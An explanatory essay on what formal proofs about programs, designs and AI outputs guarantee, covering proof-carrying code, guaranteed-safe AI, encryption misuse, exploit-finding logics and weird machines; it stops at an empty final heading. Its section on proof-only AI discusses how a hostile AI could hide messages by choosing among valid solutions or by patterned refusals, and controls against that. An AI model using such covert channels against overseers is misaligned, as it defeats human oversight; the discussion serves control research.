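# Dangerous and dual-use artifacts that pass formal verification

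## What a formal proof about an artifact establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or other design meets its specification in every case the specification covers. According to *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), engineers were routinely running automatic provers on chip designs and critical software by 2000. Such a proof ordinarily does not establish who will use the design or for what, so an attack program, a faster way to train AI or a weapon component can have a correct proof. Many such things are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses.

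Here, an artifact is the program, algorithm, circuit, molecule or device design under examination. Its specification states precisely, in a formal language, what it must do or must never do. A certificate is a machine-checkable proof that the artifact meets its specification. A proof checker is a small program that reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it.

### A sorting routine and its proof

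A sorting routine takes a list such as 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 2, 3. Testing it on a few hundred lists gives a programmer some confidence in it. A proof covers every possible list, but the programmer must first write down what "sorts correctly" means.

The obvious attempt is to require that the output be in ascending order, each item no greater than the one after it. A routine that throws its input away and returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list has no two items out of order. A proof checker would accept a certificate for this useless routine, and the checker would be right to do so. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times (mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation). That condition is too weak by itself as well, since a routine that hands back its input untouched satisfies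 it. *Week 9*, a course text that uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, joins the two conditions:

For every list xs, sort(xs) is in ascending order, and sort(xs) is a permutation of xs.

Insertion sort meets this specification. It sets aside the first item of the list, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first item into its proper place. The proof shows that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and that insertion neither loses nor duplicates anything. The empty list is already sorted, and if the routine handles every list of some length correctly, those two facts imply that it also handles every list one item longer. It therefore works for lists of any length. In Lean, the certificate is this proof, written in a few dozen lines.

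That specification does not cover speed. Computer scientists usually describe speed with an asymptotic result, which gives how the number of steps grows as inputs get very large. The steps insertion sort needs grow with the square of the list's length n, while those of the best general methods grow as n log n. Such a result may be a poor guide to inputs of practical size, and insertion sort can be faster on short lists, as the textbook chapter *Sort* points out.

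The same chapter argues that nobody can prove a specification is the right one, because the requirement starts as an informal idea in someone's head. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Specification writers can still look for mistakes. *Sort* recommends stating the requirement in two ways and proving them equivalent. For instance, one definition of "in order" might compare neighbouring items and the other items at any two positions. *Sorting*, a University of Maryland course text, derives consequences that ought to hold, such as the smallest item being at the head of the list. These methods catch a badly written condition, but two equivalent definitions of "in order" will not supply the permutation requirement if the author never thought of it.

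### What has to be trusted

Anyone who relies on a certificate also relies on the checker, the specification, and a mathematical model of the machine that will run the artifact.

The checker is the easiest of these to examine. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, one verifier for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a small checker that is itself verified. However, the widely used checker Lean had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a checker accept a proof of something false, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Running several independent checkers on the same certificate reduces this risk.

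Specifications take more human effort to check, and the effort grows with the subject. The Xena blog gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero and n to 3 refutes the statement as written. Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this error. A much larger example is the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof in 2026. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

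A proof about a program describes what the program does on an idealised processor, but a real processor's behaviour also depends on physical conditions such as temperature, voltage and the state of neighbouring memory cells. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware. In such cases the mathematics was sound, but the model left out the properties that the attackers exploited.

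There is no need to trust whoever wrote the artifact or the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of its author's skill or motives. Kleppmann sees this as a reason to have language models write proofs. If a model invents a step that does not follow, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists built a working system on this division of trust well before language models existed. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) considered a computer that has to decide whether to run a program from a stranger. The usual safeguard was a cryptographic signature showing who had produced the program. Necula objected that a signature rests on personal authority, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

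In Necula's scheme, the recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations, the conditions under which each is safe, and the conventions for exchanging data with the host. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's own software derives from the program's instructions a logical formula whose truth guarantees compliance, then checks that the attached proof proves that formula. This check is easy compared with finding the proof, which the producer does only once. The program can then run any number of times with no further safety checks.

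Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail. If an attacker alters both so that the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy and is therefore safe by the recipient's definition.

In his main case study, Necula proved that a hand-optimised assembly routine for adding up the integers in a list could safely join a larger program written in Standard ML. The policy required the routine to read only valid memory locations and to finish with an integer in the result register. It did not require the integer to be the correct sum, so a routine that always returned zero would have passed. That was acceptable because the recipient's purpose was to protect the surrounding program from corruption.

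### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of seventeen researchers from universities, companies and research institutes, extend the idea from foreign programs to AI systems. Under their approach, guaranteed-safe AI, an AI system or its output comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety, in the strongest case a formal proof. The framework has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world outside the computer;
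- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the safety specification relative to the world model.

The sorting example lacks a world model, so its specification can only relate inputs to outputs, in this case one list to another. A world model lets a specification relate inputs to outcomes, for example by ruling out any action likely to injure someone. One of the paper's nearer-term examples is translating software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of named classes of security flaw, while the world model lists the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.

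A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the paper shows that a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, which is a weak assurance for anything dangerous. The specification can be just as difficult to get right. The paper acknowledges that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

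The framework sets no conditions on how the AI was developed. Its developers may not understand its inner workings, and the guarantee still holds if the verifier and the world model establish it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can validate a proof regardless of the alignment of the AI that wrote it, meaning the degree to which the AI's behaviour matches what people want. They reason that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding one may take enormous effort, while checking a finished proof is quick and mechanical. Even a hostile and very capable AI cannot make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

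Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, and they want people, with AI assistance, to keep control of the specification. The claim about alignment is persuasive regarding the proof's validity, but it doesn't protect against a bad choice of theorem. A hostile author who also picks the specification can produce a valid certificate for a harmful program. Their wider proposal, that devices such as DNA synthesis machines should be built to run only with a proof of safety, is more contentious.

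### Proofs by the million lines

In 2023 much of this was a plan. Tegmark and Omohundro called the human effort to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel, "gargantuan", and wrote that AI did not yet have all the abilities their scheme required. By late 2026 machines had written proofs on a scale no human team had approached.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to examine it, but he ran out of memory compiling the code and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In November, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an approximately 160-year-old conjecture about the distribution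 of prime numbers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that this proof is 17.4 million lines long and that six checkers accepted it.

Similar proofs exist for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, they show that the program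 exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They do not show that a library computes the right answer, and much the same was true of the proof for Necula's list-adding routine.

When proofs are easy to produce, the scarce skill is choosing which theorem to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the formal-methods company Runtime Verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling, and the choice of suitable abstractions and assumptions.

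### Wrong specifications and harmful uses

Most warnings about machine-checked proofs concern specifications that fail to capture what people wanted. The standard example is a sorting routine that returns an empty list. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The agent's version passed every test, but the tests were a substitute for a specification that nobody had written. Mathematics has a milder version of the problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, and Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with a Lean file could easily have assumed so. The remedy in all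 these cases is a better specification or a closer reading of the existing one.

An artifact can also cause harm when its specification is exactly right. A hospital could use a verified sorting routine to order its patients by urgency, and an extortionist could use the same routine to order stolen medical records by the victims' wealth. The program and its certificate are the same in both cases, and the program does what each user wants. Adding conditions about order or permutation would not prevent the extortion, because the specification describes only lists, not how people use them.

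Dangerous artifacts that pass formal verification are like a correct sorting routine used by an extortionist, in that the proof is valid but the purpose is harmful. Someone who wants to break into a particular system can precisely specify a program that does so, and a valid proof then shows that the attack will work wherever the model of the target is accurate. Better specification and more careful checking make the attack more reliable.

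## Why the proof does not cover how the artifact is used

The extortionist's sorting routine was correct and still did harm. File encryption is a good test of whether the same is true of more serious artifacts, because its main properties are short enough to state and prove in full, and both honest businesses and criminals depend on them.

### One routine, two holders of the key

File encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with a secret key can read it. The function encrypt takes a key k and a message m, which may be any file, and returns scrambled data. The function decrypt takes a key and scrambled data and returns a file. A buyer's first concern is to get the file back unchanged:

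For every key k and every message m, decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m.

A routine that does no scrambling at all meets this condition, so the specification must also require secrecy, meaning that the scrambled data reveals nothing to anyone without the key. Cryptographers define this precisely with a game. An attacker chooses two files of equal length. A referee picks a random key, tosses a coin to select one of the files, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result. The routine has perfect secrecy if no attacker, however clever, can do better than guess which file the referee selected.

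The simplest routine that meets both conditions is the one-time pad. It uses a random key as long as the file and flips each bit of the file where the key has a 1. For the file 1011 and the key 0110, the result is 1101. Flipping the same bits again restores the file, which proves the first condition. For secrecy, suppose an attacker sees 1101. Any four-bit file could have produced it, each with exactly one key. For example, 1011 produces it with the key 0110, and 0000 produces it with the key 1101. Since all keys are equally likely, the scrambled data gives the attacker no reason to prefer one file to another. The same reasoning works for files of any length.

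Commercial software cannot use a key as long as the data it protects, so it stretches a short key into a long one. The secrecy proof must then also assume that the attacker has limited computing time and that the stretched key is as hard to predict as cryptographers believe.

Suppose backup software runs such a routine over a hospital's patient records every night, and the hospital keeps the key. If a thief steals the backup disk, the secrecy proof shows that the thief cannot read it. Ransomware runs the same routine over the same records, but the criminals who planted it keep the key and demand payment for it. The secrecy proof now shows that the hospital, which lacks the key, cannot read its own records. Both theorems are true in both cases because neither contains a term for who owns the file or who holds the key.

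A stronger proof makes ransomware more harmful. Security researchers have sometimes found mistakes in criminals' encryption and released free tools to unlock victims' files. A valid secrecy proof rules out that kind of rescue. A proof that the key restores the files also helps the criminals, because victims have more reason to pay if the key is certain to work.

Adding a condition to the specification does little to prevent misuse. The specification could require the routine to leave a copy of the key on the machine where it runs, but this would expose the data of a hospital whose computer is stolen. Criminals could also delete the copy afterwards or use an older routine that never made one.

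### The variable that the theorem lacks

Write a for the artifact and φ for its specification. The certificate proves φ(a), which is a statement about the artifact alone. Let u stand for a way of using the artifact, including who runs it, on what, and what they do with the result. Safe use is a claim about pairs of a and u:

For every u, the outcome of using a in the way u is acceptable.

Even if "acceptable" were defined formally, which is a hard problem in its own right, φ(a) could not imply that every use u of a is acceptable if even one use leads to harm. The encryption routine still meets its specification when criminals use it for extortion, so φ(a) is true and the claim about every use is false. A different or more detailed φ would not change this, because any true statement about the routine alone stays true during the extortion.

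A proof about an artifact alone can guarantee safe use only if the artifact is too limited to hurt anyone, whoever uses it, such as a program that always returns zero. To guarantee safe use of anything more capable, the theorem has to include users. It can cover all possible users, cover only permitted users, or assign probabilities to different kinds of user.

### All possible users

A guarantee that a tool is safe for every possible user has to hold for the worst of them. Almost any capable tool fails this test, including encryption and sorting software, because people are inventive and some are malicious.

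Such a guarantee is more realistic when the harm depends on the thing produced and hardly at all on the user's purpose. Critics had argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann, one of the researchers behind guaranteed-safe AI, replies that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect a person, regardless of who ordered it. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

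### Permitted users only

A narrower theorem might state that the outcome is acceptable if the person running the routine owns the files and keeps the key safe. That may well be provable. But criminals who use the routine to extort money from the hospital do not own the files, so the theorem remains true and does not apply to them.

Nobody checks the condition, because the proof checker examines the certificate and has no information about the person who downloaded the program. Necula's proof-carrying code avoided this problem because the person who set the policy also bore the risk. When criminals use a verified encryption routine to attack a hospital, the hospital bears the risk but does not set the policy for their copy.

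### A probability distribution over users

The remaining option is to estimate how likely each kind of use is and prove that the total risk stays below some limit. This resembles how regulators treat aircraft and medicines, and it would let useful tools pass, but it requires a model of the whole population of users.

If one user in a million would use an encryption routine for extortion, the chance that at least one of n users would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand users and about 63 per cent for a million. A guarantee that looks strong for each user may therefore be weak for a program that anyone can download. The estimate of one in a million would also be little better than a guess.

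People also change their behavior in response to the artifact. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. That rate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Extortionists respond more directly, by seeking out the tools that suit them.

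Ammann accepts a related limit, that guaranteed-safe AI suits problems such as managing an electrical grid, where the behaviour of many people averages out, better than problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Extortion is a problem of the second kind because it depends on one person's decision.

### People as nondeterminism

Dalrymple and colleagues need world models that include people, but they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Such a model, they remark, would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose using nondeterministic models instead. A nondeterministic model gives a set of behaviours that a person might show, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier must prove that the safety specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

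Their formal definition applies the same idea to the whole world. A world model takes the current state of the world and the AI's action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes chance, and the set is larger when the modellers know less. Such a model can be correct without being exact. In Ammann's example, a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, and it is right whether the true value is 20 or 45.

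If the model of user behaviour includes everything a person could do, the guarantee covers all possible users, but the verifier has to reject useful artifacts. If someone asks an AI for an encryption routine, for example, the verifier would have to reject every routine that works, because a user could encrypt a hospital's records and keep the key. The modellers can avoid this by leaving that behaviour out of the model. The verifier then accepts the routine, but the guarantee covers only users who behave in the ways the modellers chose to include.

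Dalrymple and colleagues argue that requiring developers to state their assumptions gives regulators and the public something to challenge. An explicit assumption that nobody will use a routine for extortion is easier to criticise than an unstated one, but it is no more likely to be true.

### Assumptions about the world

Software engineers worked on the gap between a correct program and a good outcome well before guaranteed-safe AI. Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gave a general account of it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). As Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, sums up the paper, requirements concern the environment and nothing else, where the environment means the part of the real world relevant to the software. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from the paper, distinguishes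 these terms:

- a requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true in the environment;
- domain knowledge describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it;
- a specification describes behaviour that engineers can build directly into the machine, and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

The software succeeds when the specification and the domain knowledge together imply the requirement. In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model corresponds to domain knowledge, and the "safety specification" of Dalrymple and colleagues is closer to a requirement.

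Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The software cannot carry out that wish directly, because it receives no signal when a visitor enters. It does receive a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Some facts about the turnstile connect what the software can do with what the zoo wants:

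- A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, so entries never exceed pushes.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
- A hydraulic damper keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart.

The software therefore has to keep the number of pushes from exceeding the number of coins. It unlocks the barrier only when there is an unused coin, and locks it again within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses the last one. Then entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins, which is what the zoo asked for.

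Suppose a visitor jumps over a zoo's turnstile. The software has met its specification, but someone has entered without paying. The mistake is in the domain knowledge, because visitors can enter without pushing the turnstile. Someone might discover this by watching the turnstile, but not by rechecking the software.

The zoo also wants every paying visitor to be able to enter. Software cannot guarantee this, because other visitors or a police cordon may block the way. Jackson and Zave therefore require only that the machine not prevent a paying visitor from entering. This replaces a claim about people with a weaker claim about the machine, which is reasonable for a zoo, but for a dangerous artifact the claim about people is the one that matters.

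For the encryption routine, the requirement is that the hospital can always read its records and nobody else can. The two theorems are the specification, and they establish the requirement only if the hospital alone holds the key. Ransomware makes that assumption false. Jackson and Zave separate descriptions of what is true from descriptions of what someone wants to be true. "Only the owner of a file encrypts it" is worded as a fact but expresses a wish, and a guarantee for permitted users treats it as domain knowledge.

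The turnstile software controls a lock, so it can stop a visitor from pushing, but the encryption routine controls only the data it returns. Other people decide who runs the routine, whose files it encrypts, and who keeps the key.

### Artificial intelligence that outputs only proofs

Checking the proof does remove the need to trust the artifact's producer, even if the producer is an AI that may be working against the people who use the artifact. Several researchers have therefore considered AI systems that output only a proof, or an answer with a proof attached.

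*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a debate between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks that people do not know how to build very powerful AI without it killing everyone. Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean an action with a large enough effect to save the world from such AI. He said that if an AI could make a pivotal act possible just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans, that would immediately become the obvious line of research to pursue. As a fanciful example, he imagined aliens promising to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

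He reasoned that theorem proving might not need a dangerous kind of mind. An AI might manage it with a very deep search and a huge store of fairly shallow patterns learned by practising against itself. But he was not sure, because humans do mathematics with the same abilities they use to make tools and deal with other people, so skill at proofs might bring other skills with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would interact only with a theorem prover and could do nothing except add to a library of formal facts. Its training would cover only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and would never learn to talk to people about anything else. They expect this to limit its potential to seek power.

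AI developers have since built general-purpose models instead. Claude, which wrote the Fermat proof, also writes software and holds conversations. Developers cannot make such a model safe by keeping it ignorant of the world, so any protection has to come from limiting what leaves the computer it runs on.

A one-bit oracle is the extreme case of this limit. People write down a theorem, and the AI sends its attempted proof to a checker, which reports only whether the proof is valid and then discards it. The AI cannot get a persuasive message or a malicious program past the checker, because anyone outside sees only a yes or no.

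People can get a complete design from an AI by asking questions that each settle one bit. Suppose they want a four-bit string that meets some specification, and only 0110 and 1001 do. They first ask whether a solution starts with 0, and the AI proves that one does. They then ask about 00, and the AI proves that no solution starts that way, so the string must start with 01. Two more questions lead them to 0110. Each answer comes with a proof, and the questions completely determine the result, so the AI cannot choose which solution people get. A thousand-bit design takes about a thousand questions, whether it is for a bridge or for an attack on a computer.

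### Proving that a solution is unique

It is more convenient to let the AI hand over a whole program or design, but the AI could then use steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A correct sorting routine can take many forms, because a programmer can rename variables or reorder steps without changing the result. If 1,024 (2^10) versions all pass the checker, an AI can send 10 bits of information by choosing among them. A long program offers far more choices.

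Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only supply that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the choice, meaning the amount of information the AI could send by choosing one solution over another.

Some questions clearly have only one correct answer. For example, sorting 3, 1, 2 can only give 1, 2, 3. Uniqueness is harder to establish for programs, because another program can nearly always do the same job. To make the answer unique, the specification could ask for the shortest correct program and, among those of equal length, the first in alphabetical order. But proving that no shorter program exists may be much harder than writing a good one.

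An AI can also communicate by refusing to answer. Its refusals across a hundred questions could carry up to a hundred bits, and it could refuse some questions to steer people towards others. Fixing the list of questions in advance would prevent the steering.

These measures restrict the AI but not the person asking the questions. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so any AI that answers correctly, hostile or friendly, returns the same two numbers and has no room for a hidden message. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Whoever asked for them can then read the secret messages encrypted with that number.

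### Strategic effect and harmful use

Yudkowsky's remark leaves open which theorem would be worth proving. The outputs with the largest strategic effect may also have the most harmful uses. If so, checking the AI's proofs would remove one danger but not the danger of misuse.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* looks for a realistic way to use a theorem-proving AI to prevent dangerous AI research. The plan is to earn 100 billion dollars or more with the AI's help, then build an international organisation that finds people doing such research and persuades them to stop. The post's first two suggestions for what else the AI could do for this organisation are attacking the most widely used forms of cryptography and generating zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. These tools are proposed as ways to protect the world, but criminals and hostile states would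 also want them.

Strategic power is often the ability to do things to people against their will, and a tool that provides it works for anyone who gets hold of it. Ciphers and programs have exact mathematical definitions, which makes it comparatively easy to state formally that a key decrypts a message or that an input takes control of a program. Nobody knows how to write a comparable theorem about keeping the peace.

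Ammann's post, by contrast, lists defensive applications as strategically important, including verified hardware, bug-free replacements for existing software, and protection for power grids, water supplies and transport. Ammann argues that AI which finds and fixes bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas formally verified software could let defenders stop competing with attackers altogether. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version of the same project in which an AI works out what an old program is meant to do, then writes a verified replacement.

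Ammann also describes proofs that help rivals cooperate. A country or company could use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing anything else, to show that a cluster of computers had not used more than an agreed amount of computation to train an AI. Its commercial and military secrets would stay private. Such a proof could make a treaty possible, and it gives its holder no obvious way to harm anyone.

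Defensive artifacts also have harmful uses, since a verified operating system would protect an extortionist's server as well as a hospital's. That harm is much smaller than that of a working attack on the hospital. The main disadvantage of defensive artifacts is that they take longer to have an effect. A verified replacement protects nobody until people install it, and someone first has to establish what the old program was supposed to do, while an attacker needs only one flaw and can use it immediately. Producing the proofs is less of an obstacle than it was, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show.

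The view therefore doesn't hold for every powerful output. Verified infrastructure and verifiable treaties could change a great deal while being of little use to a criminal, but they work only if many people adopt them. Power and harm overlap most in outputs that let one holder act against others without their consent, and a small group in a hurry would be most tempted to ask for those.

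## Software exploits as verified artifacts

An exploit is an input or program that makes a system do something its owner meant to prevent. Criminals use exploits to read private files or install ransomware, and software maintainers use them to find out which flaws are serious. Both groups need to know whether an exploit works, which is unusually easy to check.

### One input is enough

Suppose the owner of a program P has listed its forbidden states, such as showing one customer's file to another. A safety theorem about P has the form:

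For every input x, running P on x never reaches a forbidden state.

An exploit has to establish only the opposite:

For some input x, running P on x reaches a forbidden state.

A program P that reads 100-byte messages has 2^800 possible inputs, far too many to test, so showing that P is safe on all of them requires a proof. Showing that P is unsafe requires only one input x that makes it violate the safety property. Anyone with a copy of P can check this by running P on x, so the input is the certificate and the computer is the proof checker.

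*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) formally defines what it means to demonstrate a vulnerability in a program on a simulated processor. The processor keeps one flag for whether the run has broken the rules of the machine and another for whether a vulnerability has occurred, such as a read outside an array. An initial memory, which includes the attacker's input, demonstrates a vulnerability in T steps if the run ends after T steps with no broken rule and the vulnerability flag set. The definition is meant to let an analyst prove possession of an exploit without revealing it.

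### An unchecked index

Imagine a weather station that stores four temperature readings in memory cells 0 to 3 and an engineer's PIN in cell 4. The user types a whole number i, and the program displays the contents of cell i. The programmer wants to prove this specification:

For every i, the program reads only cells 0 to 3.

An automatic verifier translates the program and the specification into a logic problem, and a solver searches for a whole number i that makes the program read some other cell. The solver finds 4, and the verifier reports that the proof has failed and prints 4 as the counterexample. Anyone who types 4 into the weather station sees the PIN, so an attempt to prove the program safe has produced a working attack on it.

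If the programmer adds a test that rejects numbers above 3, the verifier may return −1. Once the program also rejects negative numbers, the solver finds no counterexample and the proof succeeds. An attacker with a copy of the original program could get the same numbers from the same verifier, but would have no reason to fix the program.

A counterexample is not always an attack. If cell 4 were empty, reading it would break the specification without harming anyone. The verifier can also raise a false alarm, because many verifiers simplify their task by over-approximation, treating a program as able to reach more states than it can. According to *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, over-approximation may report bugs that do not exist but will not miss a real one, while under-approximation may miss real bugs. Running the program on the reported input reveals a false alarm.

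### Logics for proving that bugs exist

Running a program confirms that an exploit works but does not help find one. A tool that searches a large program piece by piece needs rules for combining the results from each piece. The traditional rules were designed for proving programs correct.

Those rules come from a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Peter O'Hearn, a computer scientist at Facebook and University College London, published its counterpart, incorrectness logic, in 2020. The opening of O'Hearn's paper, which Bruni and Gori (2024) reproduce in their lecture slides, observes that programmers may spend most of their time reasoning about incorrectness even when they would like correctness. Each logic makes statements called triples, which consist of a condition P on the state before the program runs, the program C, and a condition Q on the state afterwards. *Gradual Exact Logic*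 (2024) sets the two definitions side by side:

- Hoare's triple {P} C {Q} is valid if every state that C can reach from a state satisfying P also satisfies Q.
- O'Hearn's triple [P] C [Q] is valid if C can reach every state satisfying Q from some state satisfying P.

If post(P) is the set of states that C can reach from P, Hoare's triple means post(P) ⊆ Q and O'Hearn's means Q ⊆ post(P).

Let C be the original weather program, and let P allow any whole number i. The Hoare triple {any i} C {the cell read is 0, 1, 2 or 3} is false, because typing 4 makes the program read cell 4. The Hoare triple {any i} C {the cell read is some whole number} is true, but it is also true of the repaired program, so a proof of it does not show whether there is a bug. O'Hearn's triple [any i] C [the cell read is 4] is true of the original program and false of the repaired one, so a proof of it shows that the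 bug is real.

Standard Hoare logic can prove the presence of bugs in simple programs, so *Outcome Logic* (2023) goes slightly too far in stating that it cannot. For example, {i = 4} C {the cell read is 4} is a valid Hoare triple that describes a failing run. But such a triple requires every run from that starting state to fail, so it cannot capture a bug that appears only with unlucky timing.

O'Hearn's triple also suits an incomplete search. If a tool has established [P] C [the cell read is 4 or 5], it may discard the 5 and keep a valid triple about 4. It can therefore skip most paths through a large program and still be right about the ones it reports. Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning*, describe this benefit as having no false positives. O'Hearn also proved that the logic is complete, meaning that every true triple has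 a proof, so in principle it can prove that any reachable bug exists. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, built a bug finder called Pulse-X on this foundation and found 15 new bugs in real software.

The triple [any i] C [the cell read is 4] does not specify which value of i leads to that read. Both an attacker and a programmer trying to reproduce the fault need that value. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) supplies triples in which every starting state that satisfies the precondition can lead to the error, so the precondition of a proved triple describes dangerous inputs.

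None of these triples includes an attacker. Vanegue's *Adversarial Logic* extends O'Hearn's logic to describe two programs running in parallel, the target and an adversary, and tracks separately what information each one has. The adversary gets a fact only if the target sends it over a shared channel or it follows from something the target has sent. An assertion in the adversary specifies its goal, and a proof shows that some run achieves it.

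In Vanegue's main example, a server picks a secret number from 0 to 255 and reports whether each guess is right, too high or too low. The server never reads forbidden memory, and no single reply to a wrong guess gives the secret away. But an adversary who keeps halving the range finds the secret in at most nine guesses, while trying every number could take 256. For a secret of n bits, the number of guesses grows in proportion to n instead of 2ⁿ. Vanegue models the adversary explicitly because the weakness exists only across a series of exchanges. He proves that every attack derived in the logic is real, and deriving one requires reasoning about only a single exploitable path.

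### From a bug to an exploit

Many bugs let an attacker at most crash a program, while others let the attacker take control of the machine. Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a formal account of the difference.

Dullien defines the intended machine as an idealised description of the states the developer had in mind and the permitted moves between them. The actual program emulates this machine on a processor whose memory can hold far more combinations of values than the intended machine has states. Some combinations represent intended states, and others occur briefly as the program moves between intended states. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

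A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the processor into a weird state. The program keeps handling inputs, but it is now working on data its code was never meant to process, so the inputs have unplanned effects. In effect the attacker has a new computer, the weird machine, whose instructions are the inputs, and an exploit is a program for it. To exploit the flaw, the attacker chooses a suitable starting point, puts the processor into a weird state and sends inputs that break one of the intended machine's security properties.

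Under this definition, an exploit must satisfy the negation of a security property that the defender has already written, so the attacker does not have to invent a specification.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers, and the security property is that nobody can obtain a secret with better odds than by guessing its password. Dullien wrote one version that keeps everything in a plain array and another that uses linked lists, in which each entry records where the next entry is. The imagined attacker can pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of its memory outside the processor's registers.

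One bit flip is enough to extract another user's secret from the linked-list version, because a changed address makes the program misread part of one entry as another. Dullien proves this by showing a complete, successful attack. The flip helps very little against the array version. An attacker without it could do as well with at most 10,000 more exchanges with the server, and there are more than four billion possible passwords. The array proof must cover every state that a flip could produce, and Dullien leaves readers to confirm two of its lemmas by inspecting the code.

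Both versions implement the same intended machine, so a verifier that assumed reliable memory would not favor the array. The result also shows that proofs of non-exploitability are possible, though Dullien expects them to be extremely difficult for complex systems. Experts have often wrongly declared flaws harmless, and he cites examples from the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server.

### AI systems and automatic checks

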